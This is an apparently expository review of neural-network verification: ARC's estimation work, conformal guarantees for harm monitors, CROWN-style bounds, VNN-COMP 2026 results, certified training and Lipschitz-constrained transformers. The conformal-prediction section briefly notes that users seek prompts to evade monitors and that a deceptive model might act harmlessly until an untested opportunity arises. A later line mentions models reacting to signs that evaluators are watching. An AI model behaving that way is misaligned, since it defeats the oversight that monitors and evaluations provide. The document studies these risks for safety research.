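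ARC's best result so far avoids running the network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes an algorithm that passes an approximate probability distribution through a plain feed-forward network, layer by layer. This resembles abstract interpretation, except that it gives an estimate without guaranteed bounds. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Using as much computation as N samples, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

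Those networks were untrained, with random parameters. The guarantee in the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), holds only on average over random parameters and as the layers become very wide. Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign.

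If the plan worked, it could support a claim such as "on this distribution of prompts, the model takes a catastrophic action less than once in a trillion replies". ARC would need an estimator for trained networks, a good description of the prompts people send, and a reliable test for what counts as catastrophic. The same researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. The forecasting question requires a sound proof, so even a very good estimate wouldn't satisfy it.

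### Guarantees from past examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee for a network of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. Suppose a monitor gives each reply a suspicion score, and a developer has collected 999 harmful replies that were not used to train the monitor. The developer sets the alarm to go off at or above the tenth-lowest score among these replies.

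If a new harmful reply from the same source is statistically indistinguishable from the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the reply only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the probability of a miss is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer uses the kth-lowest score, where k is the largest whole number no greater than α(n + 1).

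The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model or the monitor works. It supports the claim that a monitor catches at least 99% of harmful replies like those in the collection. But the guarantee is an average over possible collections and new replies, so the monitor could miss every example of one unusual kind of harm. Very low miss rates also require a lot of data, with a useful threshold for a miss rate of one in a million requiring at least 999,999 harmful examples.

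The guarantee also fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones. Users look for prompts that get past monitors, developers replace models, and a deceptive model might behave harmlessly until it has an opportunity that no test gave it. Conformal prediction depends on the assumption that a model's unseen behaviour resembles what people have already observed, which ARC's methods are meant to avoid. To use conformal prediction for alignment, a developer would need separate evidence that the model won't change its behaviour when the stakes are real.

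## How large a network can be verified, and how precisely

Conformal prediction works for a model of any size because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. A proof about the network has to account for the computation in every layer. Optimists expect better abstractions to keep such proofs possible as networks grow, as they did for software at Airbus, while sceptics expect verifiers to lose precision faster than researchers can restore it.

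### Bounding a small network

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how the leading verifiers work and where they lose precision. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let the network compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = x₁ − x₂
r₁ = ReLU(h₁)
r₂ = ReLU(h₂)
y = r₁ + r₂ − x₁

Checking the cases by hand shows that y always equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose we want a verifier to prove that y always stays between −0.5 and 1.5.

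Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each value, layer by layer. To get the upper bound on a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound. For the lower bound, it swaps the two. Here h₁ and h₂ each get [−2, 2], and r₁ and r₂ each get [0, 2]. The upper bound on y is then 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the lower bound is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the method proves neither claim.

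CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. Like DeepPoly, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For h between −2 and 2, these are

λh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ h/2 + 1,

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its line until only the inputs are left. For the upper bound, this gives

y ≤ (h₁/2 + 1) + (h₂/2 + 1) − x₁ = x₁ + 2 − x₁ = 2.

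That is much better than 5, but still not enough. For the lower bound,

y ≥ λh₁ + λh₂ − x₁ = (2λ − 1)x₁.

If λ is 0 or 1, this is −1 at worst, which is no better than intervals.

A later version, α-CROWN, tunes every λ by gradient ascent, the kind of search developers use to train networks. The lower bound in the example is −|2λ − 1|, so the search moves λ to ½ and the bound rises to 0, which is exact. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad search loosens the bound without making it unsound.

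### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Tuning can't improve the upper bound of 2. When both inputs are 0, h₁ and h₂ are 0, so the real ReLUs output 0. But the upper line allows each ReLU to output as much as 1, so the analysis can't rule out y = 2.

Using different lines wouldn't help, because the tightest convex shape around the graph of one ReLU is a triangle, and in this example the triangle contains the point where h = 0 and r = 1. Any method that encloses the two ReLUs separately in convex shapes must therefore allow both outputs to be 1 at once. Salman and co-authors called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in a 2019 paper.

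A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing both neurons together. The inequality

r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

holds at all four corners of the input square. The left side is a convex function and the right side is linear, so it must also hold everywhere inside the square. Substituting it into the formula for y gives y ≤ 1, which is exact.

This is the kind of progress optimists have in mind, because a richer abstraction removes a false alarm that tuning the old one could not remove. The richer abstraction also takes more computation. A square has four corners, but the set of allowed changes to a small colour image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² corners. A practical method therefore has to relax small groups of neurons, much as Astrée grouped variables into small packs. Researchers are still working on such methods, for example in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*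 (2026).

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and keeps splitting those whose bounds are too loose. Splitting on the sign of h₁ gives one case where h₁ is at least 0 and r₁ equals h₁, and another where h₁ is negative and r₁ is 0. For the small network, the upper bound is still 2 in both cases after this first split. Splitting on h₂ as well gives four cases, in which y equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁. None of these can exceed 1, so the proof is complete.

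If k neurons can switch between zero and positive, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases to check. A verifier rarely needs to check them all, because it stops splitting a case once the bound is good enough. But with 60 such neurons, it could have to check about 10¹⁸ in the worst case.

A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. Cutting the input square into four equal squares lowers CROWN's upper bound on y from 2 to 1.5, and cutting it into 16 lowers the bound to 1.25. This works well when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of six inputs gives 64 boxes, while halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs gives about 10⁹²⁵.

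The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned slopes with branch and bound. When it calculates bounds for a case, it includes the assumption that defines the case as a penalty with its own adjustable weight. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each case, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once.

### What NP-completeness rules out

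The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable, because networks can encode logic puzzles. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 when that clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per clause can count the failures. For each input x, the quantity x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the network can also flag inputs that are neither true nor false. Proving that every unflagged input has at least one failure is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

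VNN-COMP includes a benchmark made this way, from 100 random formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 in 2026. The theorem guarantees that some networks are intractable to verify, but it gives little information about how large a typical trained network can be before this happens.

### What VNN-COMP 2026 measured

The annual competition is the best source on that question. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. Research groups propose the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

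Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which tests tiny networks that classify sentences. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the tiny network that takes the list as input. The winner solved all 1,080 of these instances. Without them, its success rate would have been 91%.

Here are its results on seven of the benchmarks:

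| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
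| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 190 came from five image-classifier benchmarks, including one whose networks had been trained to be easier to certify. All these networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs. For four of the five, the benchmark's proposers deliberately selected hard instances, so the failure rates overstate how often verifiers fail on such networks.

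A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982, though some of the difference is because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

### Why the largest network was not the hardest

The VGG16 benchmark makes network verification look more scalable than it is. It has 18 instances, all on the same network, and each covers only inputs near one particular image. The allowed changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

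A verifier needs to relax a ReLU only if the ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. When a perturbation is small, most neurons stay on one side of zero, so the verifier can treat them exactly. A change to one pixel also affects only a few neurons in the first layer, because each neuron there takes input from a small window of the image. Most of the 138 million parameters then act as fixed multipliers in a long but simple calculation.

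The quadrotor benchmark, by contrast, has only 275 parameters, but it requires proving that a controller is stable throughout regions of possible states. Only two of the 13 tools proved any of its 68 true properties, while four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) shows how much computation the small network takes. Its system, Scepter, solved all 80 quadrotor problems by splitting the inputs, and needed up to 19 seconds for each. Scepter analysed a median of 6.27 million regions per second, and at that rate it could analyse more than 100 million in 19 seconds. When an older library calculated the bounds, the same splitting procedure solved only 12 problems within 25 seconds each.

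Scepter is fast because it works out which neurons affect which only once for each architecture. This is much of the work in an analysis, and it depends on the architecture rather than the trained parameters. Scepter then generates a program that does only the arithmetic. The program still works after a developer retrains the network, which meets one of the conditions for the optimistic forecast, at least for speed.

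The same approach let Scepter run the DeepPoly analysis on VGG16, which has 13.6 million neurons by the researchers' count. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly implementation finished analyzing had about 968,000. This fourteenfold increase in size came entirely from better engineering. In exact arithmetic, Scepter's bounds are identical to those of the general analysis it replaces, so it can handle larger networks, but its results are no more precise.

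In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN timed out on VGG16 after 1,000 seconds, although it had proved all 18 VGG16 properties in the competition. Whether a verifier succeeds on a given network can thus depend on the inputs, settings and hardware.

### Progress since 2020

The competition began in 2020, and α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Its developers have steadily improved it without changing the basic method, linear bounds with branching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's report that a new way of discarding already-proved regions cut the running time on stability problems like the quadrotor's by more than half.

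Participation has grown too. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight teams and 12 regular benchmarks. The competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, and 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks in 2026.

It's hard to tell from these reports how fast verifiers are improving. The set of benchmarks changes every year, and proposers often remove instances that have become too easy. One benchmark rewrites old networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. A success rate of 94% in 2026 therefore can't be compared with a rate from 2022. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

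The collision-avoidance benchmark comes closest to a fixed measure of progress. It consists of 45 small networks and ten properties from 2017, when verification took anywhere from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware.

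Progress in network size is less clear. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, which joined the benchmarks in 2022, and the vision transformers date from 2023. Nobody has yet replaced them with a network close to the size of a modern language model.

### Where the memory goes

Large models already run on many GPUs at once, so it might be possible to verify them the same way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this by adapting two methods for splitting a network across GPUs.

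The first method splits the calculation for every layer across GPUs. With two GPUs, it nearly halved the memory each one needed. Computing precise bounds inside the split layers would have required a lot of communication between the GPUs, so the method used intervals there instead. The intervals caused errors of up to 792 in the bounds on a network with six layers of only 256 neurons each. That error was about 140 times as large as on a four-layer network, or roughly a factor of 12 for each added layer.

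The second method divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps part of the parameters and assembles a full layer just before using it. This gave bounds bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, so the drift of hundreds of units came from the cruder abstraction, with little contribution from the size of the network.

But dividing the parameters saves memory only if they take up most of it. On wide networks without branching, the second method cut peak memory by 34% to 39%. With branching it saved nothing, because α,β-CROWN stores a separate slope for every combination of neuron, case and bound. For a network with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Processing fewer cases at once reduced the total to about 0.2 gigabytes, but the verifier then needs more rounds to process the same number of cases.

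By a rough calculation, running CROWN on a language model could take far more memory than a single GPU has. To draw the two lines for a neuron, CROWN needs bounds on that neuron's input, so it has to repeat the backward calculation for neurons throughout the network. Suppose a model represents each token with 2,048 numbers and the prompt has 1,000 tokens. Each layer then holds about 2 million numbers. Writing a linear formula for each of them in terms of the 2 million in an earlier layer takes about 4 trillion coefficients. At four bytes each, they fill 17 terabytes, about 200 times the memory of the GPU that ran Scepter.

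Better software could shrink this, since a verifier can compute the formulas in batches and skip coefficients that must be zero. Scepter saves a lot this way on image networks, where each neuron depends on only a small window of its input. Attention leaves fewer coefficients to skip, because a token can depend on every token before it.

### Transformers

The transformers in the competition are far simpler than those in use. They have two or three layers, three attention heads, and a normalisation step that is easier to analyse than the usual one. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. Even on these models, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, each of which allowed every input value to change by at most 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose wrong answers.

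Memory is also a problem here. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified one of these models, its parameters took up 0.3 megabytes, but the verifier needed about a gigabyte.

Attention is difficult because it multiplies quantities that vary together. For each token j that a head can read, the head computes a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ
aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
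output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The query q comes from the current token, and the key kⱼ and value vⱼ come from token j. If the whole prompt can change, q, kⱼ and vⱼ can all change, and so can the weights that multiply the values.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines how hard it is to find the worst case for a single attention head. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm can compute the worst case exactly for the usual kinds of input region. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by more than a small amount, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the worst case well, under the usual assumptions about complexity. Ataei traces this difficulty to the product of query and key rather than to the softmax, which turns scores into weights and is often blamed.

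For text, one way around this result is to restrict each token to a fixed list of values, such as a few synonyms. The worst case for one head can then be computed efficiently even when the query varies. This advantage shrinks in deeper layers. With two options at each of 20 positions, a head in the second layer may receive any of about a million combinations.

For the general case, Ataei developed a relaxation that handles the score, the weight and the value together. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so making the perturbation ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. Methods such as CROWN bound each operation separately and add up the worst cases, even when these can't occur together.

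Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. It gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, usually by a factor of 4 to 20. This may be the best evidence so far that a specialised abstraction can be useful on a real language model. But each bound covers only one head and a small change to its input. A proof about the whole model would have to carry the bounds through 12 layers of heads and other components, and the hardness result already applies to the first head.

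Other researchers aim to verify whole models. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by Duong and co-authors on ZonoGPT, whose title describes it as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. Proving a broad property of even a small trained GPT with ZonoGPT would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than another proof about VGG16.

### From 138 million parameters to a trillion

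A trillion-parameter model is about 7,000 times the size of VGG16. Airbus's flight-control code grew about eightfold between the A340 and the A380, and Astrée's developers adapted the analyser in less than a year. Growing 7,000-fold takes a little more than four eightfold increases, so someone who took the analogy literally might expect proofs about trillion-parameter models within about five years.

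Computing time wouldn't rule this out either. Astrée took 15 times as long to analyse 5.7 times as many lines, on the flight programs for which its developers published comparable figures. If network verification scaled the same way, 7,000 times as many parameters would take about a million times as long. The VGG16 instances had an average time limit of 20 minutes, and a million times that is 38 years on one GPU, or about a day and a half on 10,000 GPUs.

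The problem with this calculation is its starting point. If we start instead from the vision transformers, which have 76,000 parameters and many properties still unproved, a trillion parameters is 13 million times as many. Even the forecasting question's threshold of a billion is 13,000 times as many.

In one of their memory tests, Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion parameters. The network had a single hidden layer, so there was almost no depth over which the bounds could lose precision. The result therefore doesn't suggest that billion-parameter language models can soon be verified.

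Lines of code are a better measure of how hard flight software is to verify than parameters are for networks. A longer flight program mostly contains more copies of the same components, such as filters, so one new abstract domain could remove alarms throughout it. When a network grows, its neurons usually read from more neurons or the calculation passes through more layers, which is unlike adding another copy of a filter.

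Depth is especially important because errors can multiply from layer to layer. If each layer made the bounds another 10% too wide, they would be about 3 times too wide after 12 layers and nearly 14,000 times too wide after 100. At that rate, a fourfold improvement in precision would offset only about 15 layers of growth. Real errors may not grow this regularly, and training might keep them small.

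Better units would be the number of neurons that can switch within the chosen input set, the number of inputs that vary independently, and how much each layer loosens the bounds. On all three, a language model given arbitrary prompts is much further from VGG16 than the factor of 7,000 suggests. The record so far gives reason for optimism about running today's analyses on larger networks, but little evidence that they will stay precise on deep transformers with broad input sets.

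### A scaling test

A controlled experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would train transformers of the same design with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and try to prove the same properties of each over the same sets of prompts. They would fix the verifier in advance and increase its computing budget in proportion to model size.

The researchers should also measure the gap between the worst case the verifier can't rule out and the worst case a thorough search can find. If they only counted proofs, a verifier that failed narrowly would get the same score as one that failed by a wide margin. Suppose a model's score for refusing a request must stay above its score for complying. If the search can reduce refusal's lead to 2 and the verifier guarantees a lead of at least 1.5, the gap is 0.5. If the verifier can guarantee only that the lead is at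 least −500, it has proved nothing useful, even if the model is safe.

Sceptics would have to drop the argument from size if the gap stayed about the same from a million parameters to a billion, or if each new abstraction reduced it by a similar factor at every size. If the gap instead grew by a steady factor with each added layer, despite several years of work on abstractions, optimists would need to explain why the next abstraction should be different. The prompts should include broad sets, such as every request of up to 100 words on one subject, because a constant gap on tiny perturbations would only show that verifying local robustness scales.

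## Whether large models can be built to be analysable

The flight-control code that Astrée analysed already followed rules that happened to make analysis easier, such as a ban on recursion. Developers can also make neural networks easier to analyse, either by training an ordinary design until its bounds become tight or by using only layers whose sensitivity they can calculate. Both approaches work on image classifiers but reduce their accuracy somewhat. The loss has so far been much greater for language models.

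### Training against the worst case

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Certified training tries to reduce the loss on the worst input in a small ball around each training example, instead of on the example itself. For an input x with correct label y, this worst-case loss is

L*(x, y) = the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

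Computing it exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so researchers use one estimate that may be too low and another that may be too high:

1. An attack searches the ball for a harmful input, x_adv. The loss on x_adv is too low if a worse input exists.
2. Interval propagation gives a guaranteed lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label. The loss computed from these bounds, called the verified loss, is never below the true worst case.
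3. The training program changes the parameters slightly to reduce one or both losses, then moves on to the next examples. It usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, which keeps training stable.

Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by z. The usual loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the attack cuts the lead to 1, the adversarial loss is 0.31. If interval propagation can guarantee only that the lead is at least −2, the verified loss is 2.13. The true worst-case loss lies between these two values.

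Training on attacks alone produces networks that seem robust but are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a network trained this way on handwritten digits classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten. A network trained on interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 98.26%, meaning it provably classified that share of the images correctly throughout the ball around each one. Its ordinary accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower than the first network's.

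Training on the verified loss alone costs more accuracy on harder images. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed a simple compromise called MTL-IBP, which mixes the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L_ver(x, y),

where L_ver is the verified loss and α is between 0 and 1. In the example above, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 2.13, or about 0.49. A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. The mixture can be lower than the true worst case, so a low training loss proves nothing, and a verifier still has to check the finished network.

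CROWN gives much tighter bounds than intervals, but De Palma and colleagues explain that training with tighter bounds makes the loss harder to minimise. One reason is that some of these bounds change discontinuously. DeepPoly, for example, bounds a ReLU from below with either 0 or x, and a tiny change in a parameter can switch it from one line to the other. Interval bounds change continuously, which makes the loss easier to minimise. De Palma and colleagues also found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss didn't necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

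### What it costs in accuracy

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark built from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report how α,β-CROWN did on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
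| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, and good uncertified networks classify more than 95% of its images correctly. The standard network for radius 2/255 therefore makes at least three times as many mistakes as those networks, and the one for 8/255 makes more than eight times as many. Even at the larger radius, people can barely see the change.

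Widening the first network raised its accuracy by 1.8 points but cut its certified accuracy by 5.8 points. The wide network may still be at least as robust. If every timeout were a true property that the verifier failed to prove, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. Widening may therefore have made the network both better and harder to verify, even though its developers had trained it for verification. The 1,433 timeouts alone took almost 400 hours of computing.

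Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned older and newer methods equally carefully and compared them over a range of trade-offs. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found only marginal improvement since researchers first trained networks on interval bounds in 2018. At smaller radii the newer methods were clearly better, and careful tuning gained another point or two of both accuracy and certified accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images, which inflates the results. Every method did worse when they tuned it on separate images.

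Large images have been harder still. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues compared the best results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network kept 57.7% accuracy under attacks of radius 4/255, while the best verified accuracy was 9.54%, at the smaller radius of 1/255 and on shrunken images.

### What a certifiable network can express

These losses could come from immature methods or from a limit on what certifiable networks can do. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev ruled out the simplest such limit. They proved that for any continuous function and any margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function and lets interval analysis find the function's range over every box, both to within that margin. The choice of network matters because interval analysis can give different ranges for networks that compute the same function. For example, it can give twice the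 true range for (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), but it gives the exact range for the equivalent expression 2x₁.

The proof builds the function from small bumps on a grid, which takes an enormous network if there are many inputs. With ten grid points per input, a collision-avoidance network with five inputs would need about 100,000 bumps. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so the same grid would have 10³⁰⁷² points. Smaller networks may work, but the theorem doesn't show how to build them.

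The same three researchers later proved that no network can classify even three points in such a way that interval analysis proves every reasonable robustness requirement about them. This is compatible with their earlier theorem, because there the designer can choose a network to suit the requirement, whereas here the network is fixed first. In 2024, Baader, Müller and colleagues showed that tighter methods are also limited. If a method relaxes one neuron at a time, it can't exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes certain very simple functions, such as the larger of two numbers. Branch and bound can get past these limits.

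Another option is an architecture with a structure that a verifier can use directly. Two-level lattice networks, which have their own VNN-COMP benchmark, output the largest of several minimums of linear functions:

f(x) = max over groups j of (min over i in group j of ℓᵢ(x)).

To prove that f never exceeds c, a verifier checks for each group that no permitted input makes all of the group's linear functions exceed c. Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The largest networks in the benchmark have only 64 linear functions and 64 groups. Most tools can't read this structure, so the benchmark's proposer rewrote it as an ordinary network, which takes up to 67 million parameters. Every ReLU network can be written in this lattice form, but the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so the form is useful mainly when a designer starts with it.

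### A certifiable network with two billion parameters

The approach that has scaled furthest limits how sensitive each layer can be. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. A chain of layers is at worst as sensitive as the product of its layers' constants. If the scores of a classifier are L-Lipschitz in ordinary Euclidean distance, its answer can't change within a radius of

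(top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls while the second rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this certificate requires only one run of the network and no separate verifier. But for an ordinary network, the product of the constants is usually far too pessimistic. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each would give a bound of about 10¹⁵.

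*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this waste by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances. Every layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion. On ImageNet it reaches 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. An earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained on the same images, reached 49.3% and 37.6%. The best ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy.

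The radius for these figures is 36/255 in Euclidean distance, which isn't comparable with the radii in the table. It allows a change of 36 brightness levels to one value, or of less than a tenth of a level to every value in an image the size of VGG16's input. At a radius of 1, about seven times as large, accuracy falls to 41.0% and certified accuracy to 22.4%. The guarantee also assumes exactly orthogonal matrices. The training program only approximates them, and corrects the drift after each pass through the data, so a strict proof must allow for the remaining error and for rounding.

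Still, LipNeXt is good evidence that a billion parameters are not too many to certify. Its certified accuracy was still rising slowly with size, from 40.3% at 1 billion parameters to 41.2% at 2 billion. However, the certified property is still local robustness, and the network has no attention. Hu and colleagues left attention out because its sensitivity is hard to control. Instead, they mixed information across the image by shifting some values to neighbouring positions.

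### Smooth language models

Standard attention has no Lipschitz bound. Its scores multiply queries by keys, both of which grow with the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit. Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, divides a list of numbers by their spread, which magnifies tiny changes when the numbers are almost equal. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes smoother replacements for both.

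*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test. The researchers removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores and limited every weight matrix after each training step. A transformer layer normally adds its result to its input, which can double the Lipschitz bound each time, so they used a weighted average of the two instead.

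A small model trained on Shakespeare did well with a bound below 2. The results were much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest, with four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

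A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, since even a large lead would give a safe radius of around 10⁻²⁶³. The model's real sensitivity is probably far lower. On a sample of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A better way to calculate the bound might therefore give a much lower figure, but Newhouse and colleagues left that to future work.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this drawback is inherent in any global smoothness constraint. Attention often has to put nearly all its weight on one token, for example when a model copies a name from earlier in a prompt. To put 99% of its weight on one token out of 1,000, an attention head must score that token about 11.5 higher than the rest. A smoothness constraint limits how fast scores can change, so it pushes the head towards giving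 similar tokens similar weights. The bounds also compound from layer to layer, and they measure distance between lists of numbers rather than between strings of text.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) at least partly answers the objection about distance. It certifies text classifiers against a limited number of character edits, though these too need special training. The point about sharpness is harder to answer, because adding "not" to an instruction should sometimes reverse what a model does. Safety also requires some sharp changes, such as refusing a request when one word makes it dangerous. A more suitable constraint would make the model insensitive only to particular things, such as hints that evaluators are watching. Agarwal and colleagues did no experiments on this, and the results from Newhouse and colleagues show a large tradeoff for only one set of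 methods.

Depth also makes certified training with interval bounds difficult. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that on a deeper image network, the interval bounds either had no effect on the MTL-IBP loss or made it explode, though a variant that mixes the logarithms of the losses stayed stable. One of the two small vision transformers in VNN-COMP was trained with an interval loss weighted at only 0.01.

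### Converting a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose analysing a simpler model that imitates the transformer, called a weighted automaton, instead of the transformer itself. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. It scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path that reads the string, then adding the products. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and simplifying these automata.

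The conversion starts by rewriting attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. The next step is to fill in a table H with the model's output f for every combination of a beginning p and an ending s, up to a chosen length:

H[p, s] = f(p followed by s).

If the table has rank r, meaning that every other row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, then an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on strings up to that length. Otherwise the automaton approximates the model with a bounded error. A proof about the automaton would then carry over to the model only if it left a margin larger than that error.

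The table is too large to fill in. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings of up to two tokens and just as many endings, so the table has more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, each of which requires running the model. The theorem also covers only a single attention layer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential amount of computation kept them from trying the method on real transformers. The method would become interesting if someone could find the automaton from a small sample of the table, which would require real models to behave very regularly.

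### Who would accept the restrictions

The rules for flight software required Airbus to change little, because they were already standard practice. AI developers choose architectures for capability. Few would accept a model that predicts barely half as many tokens correctly in return for a guarantee about small changes to its input, especially while competitors face no such restriction.

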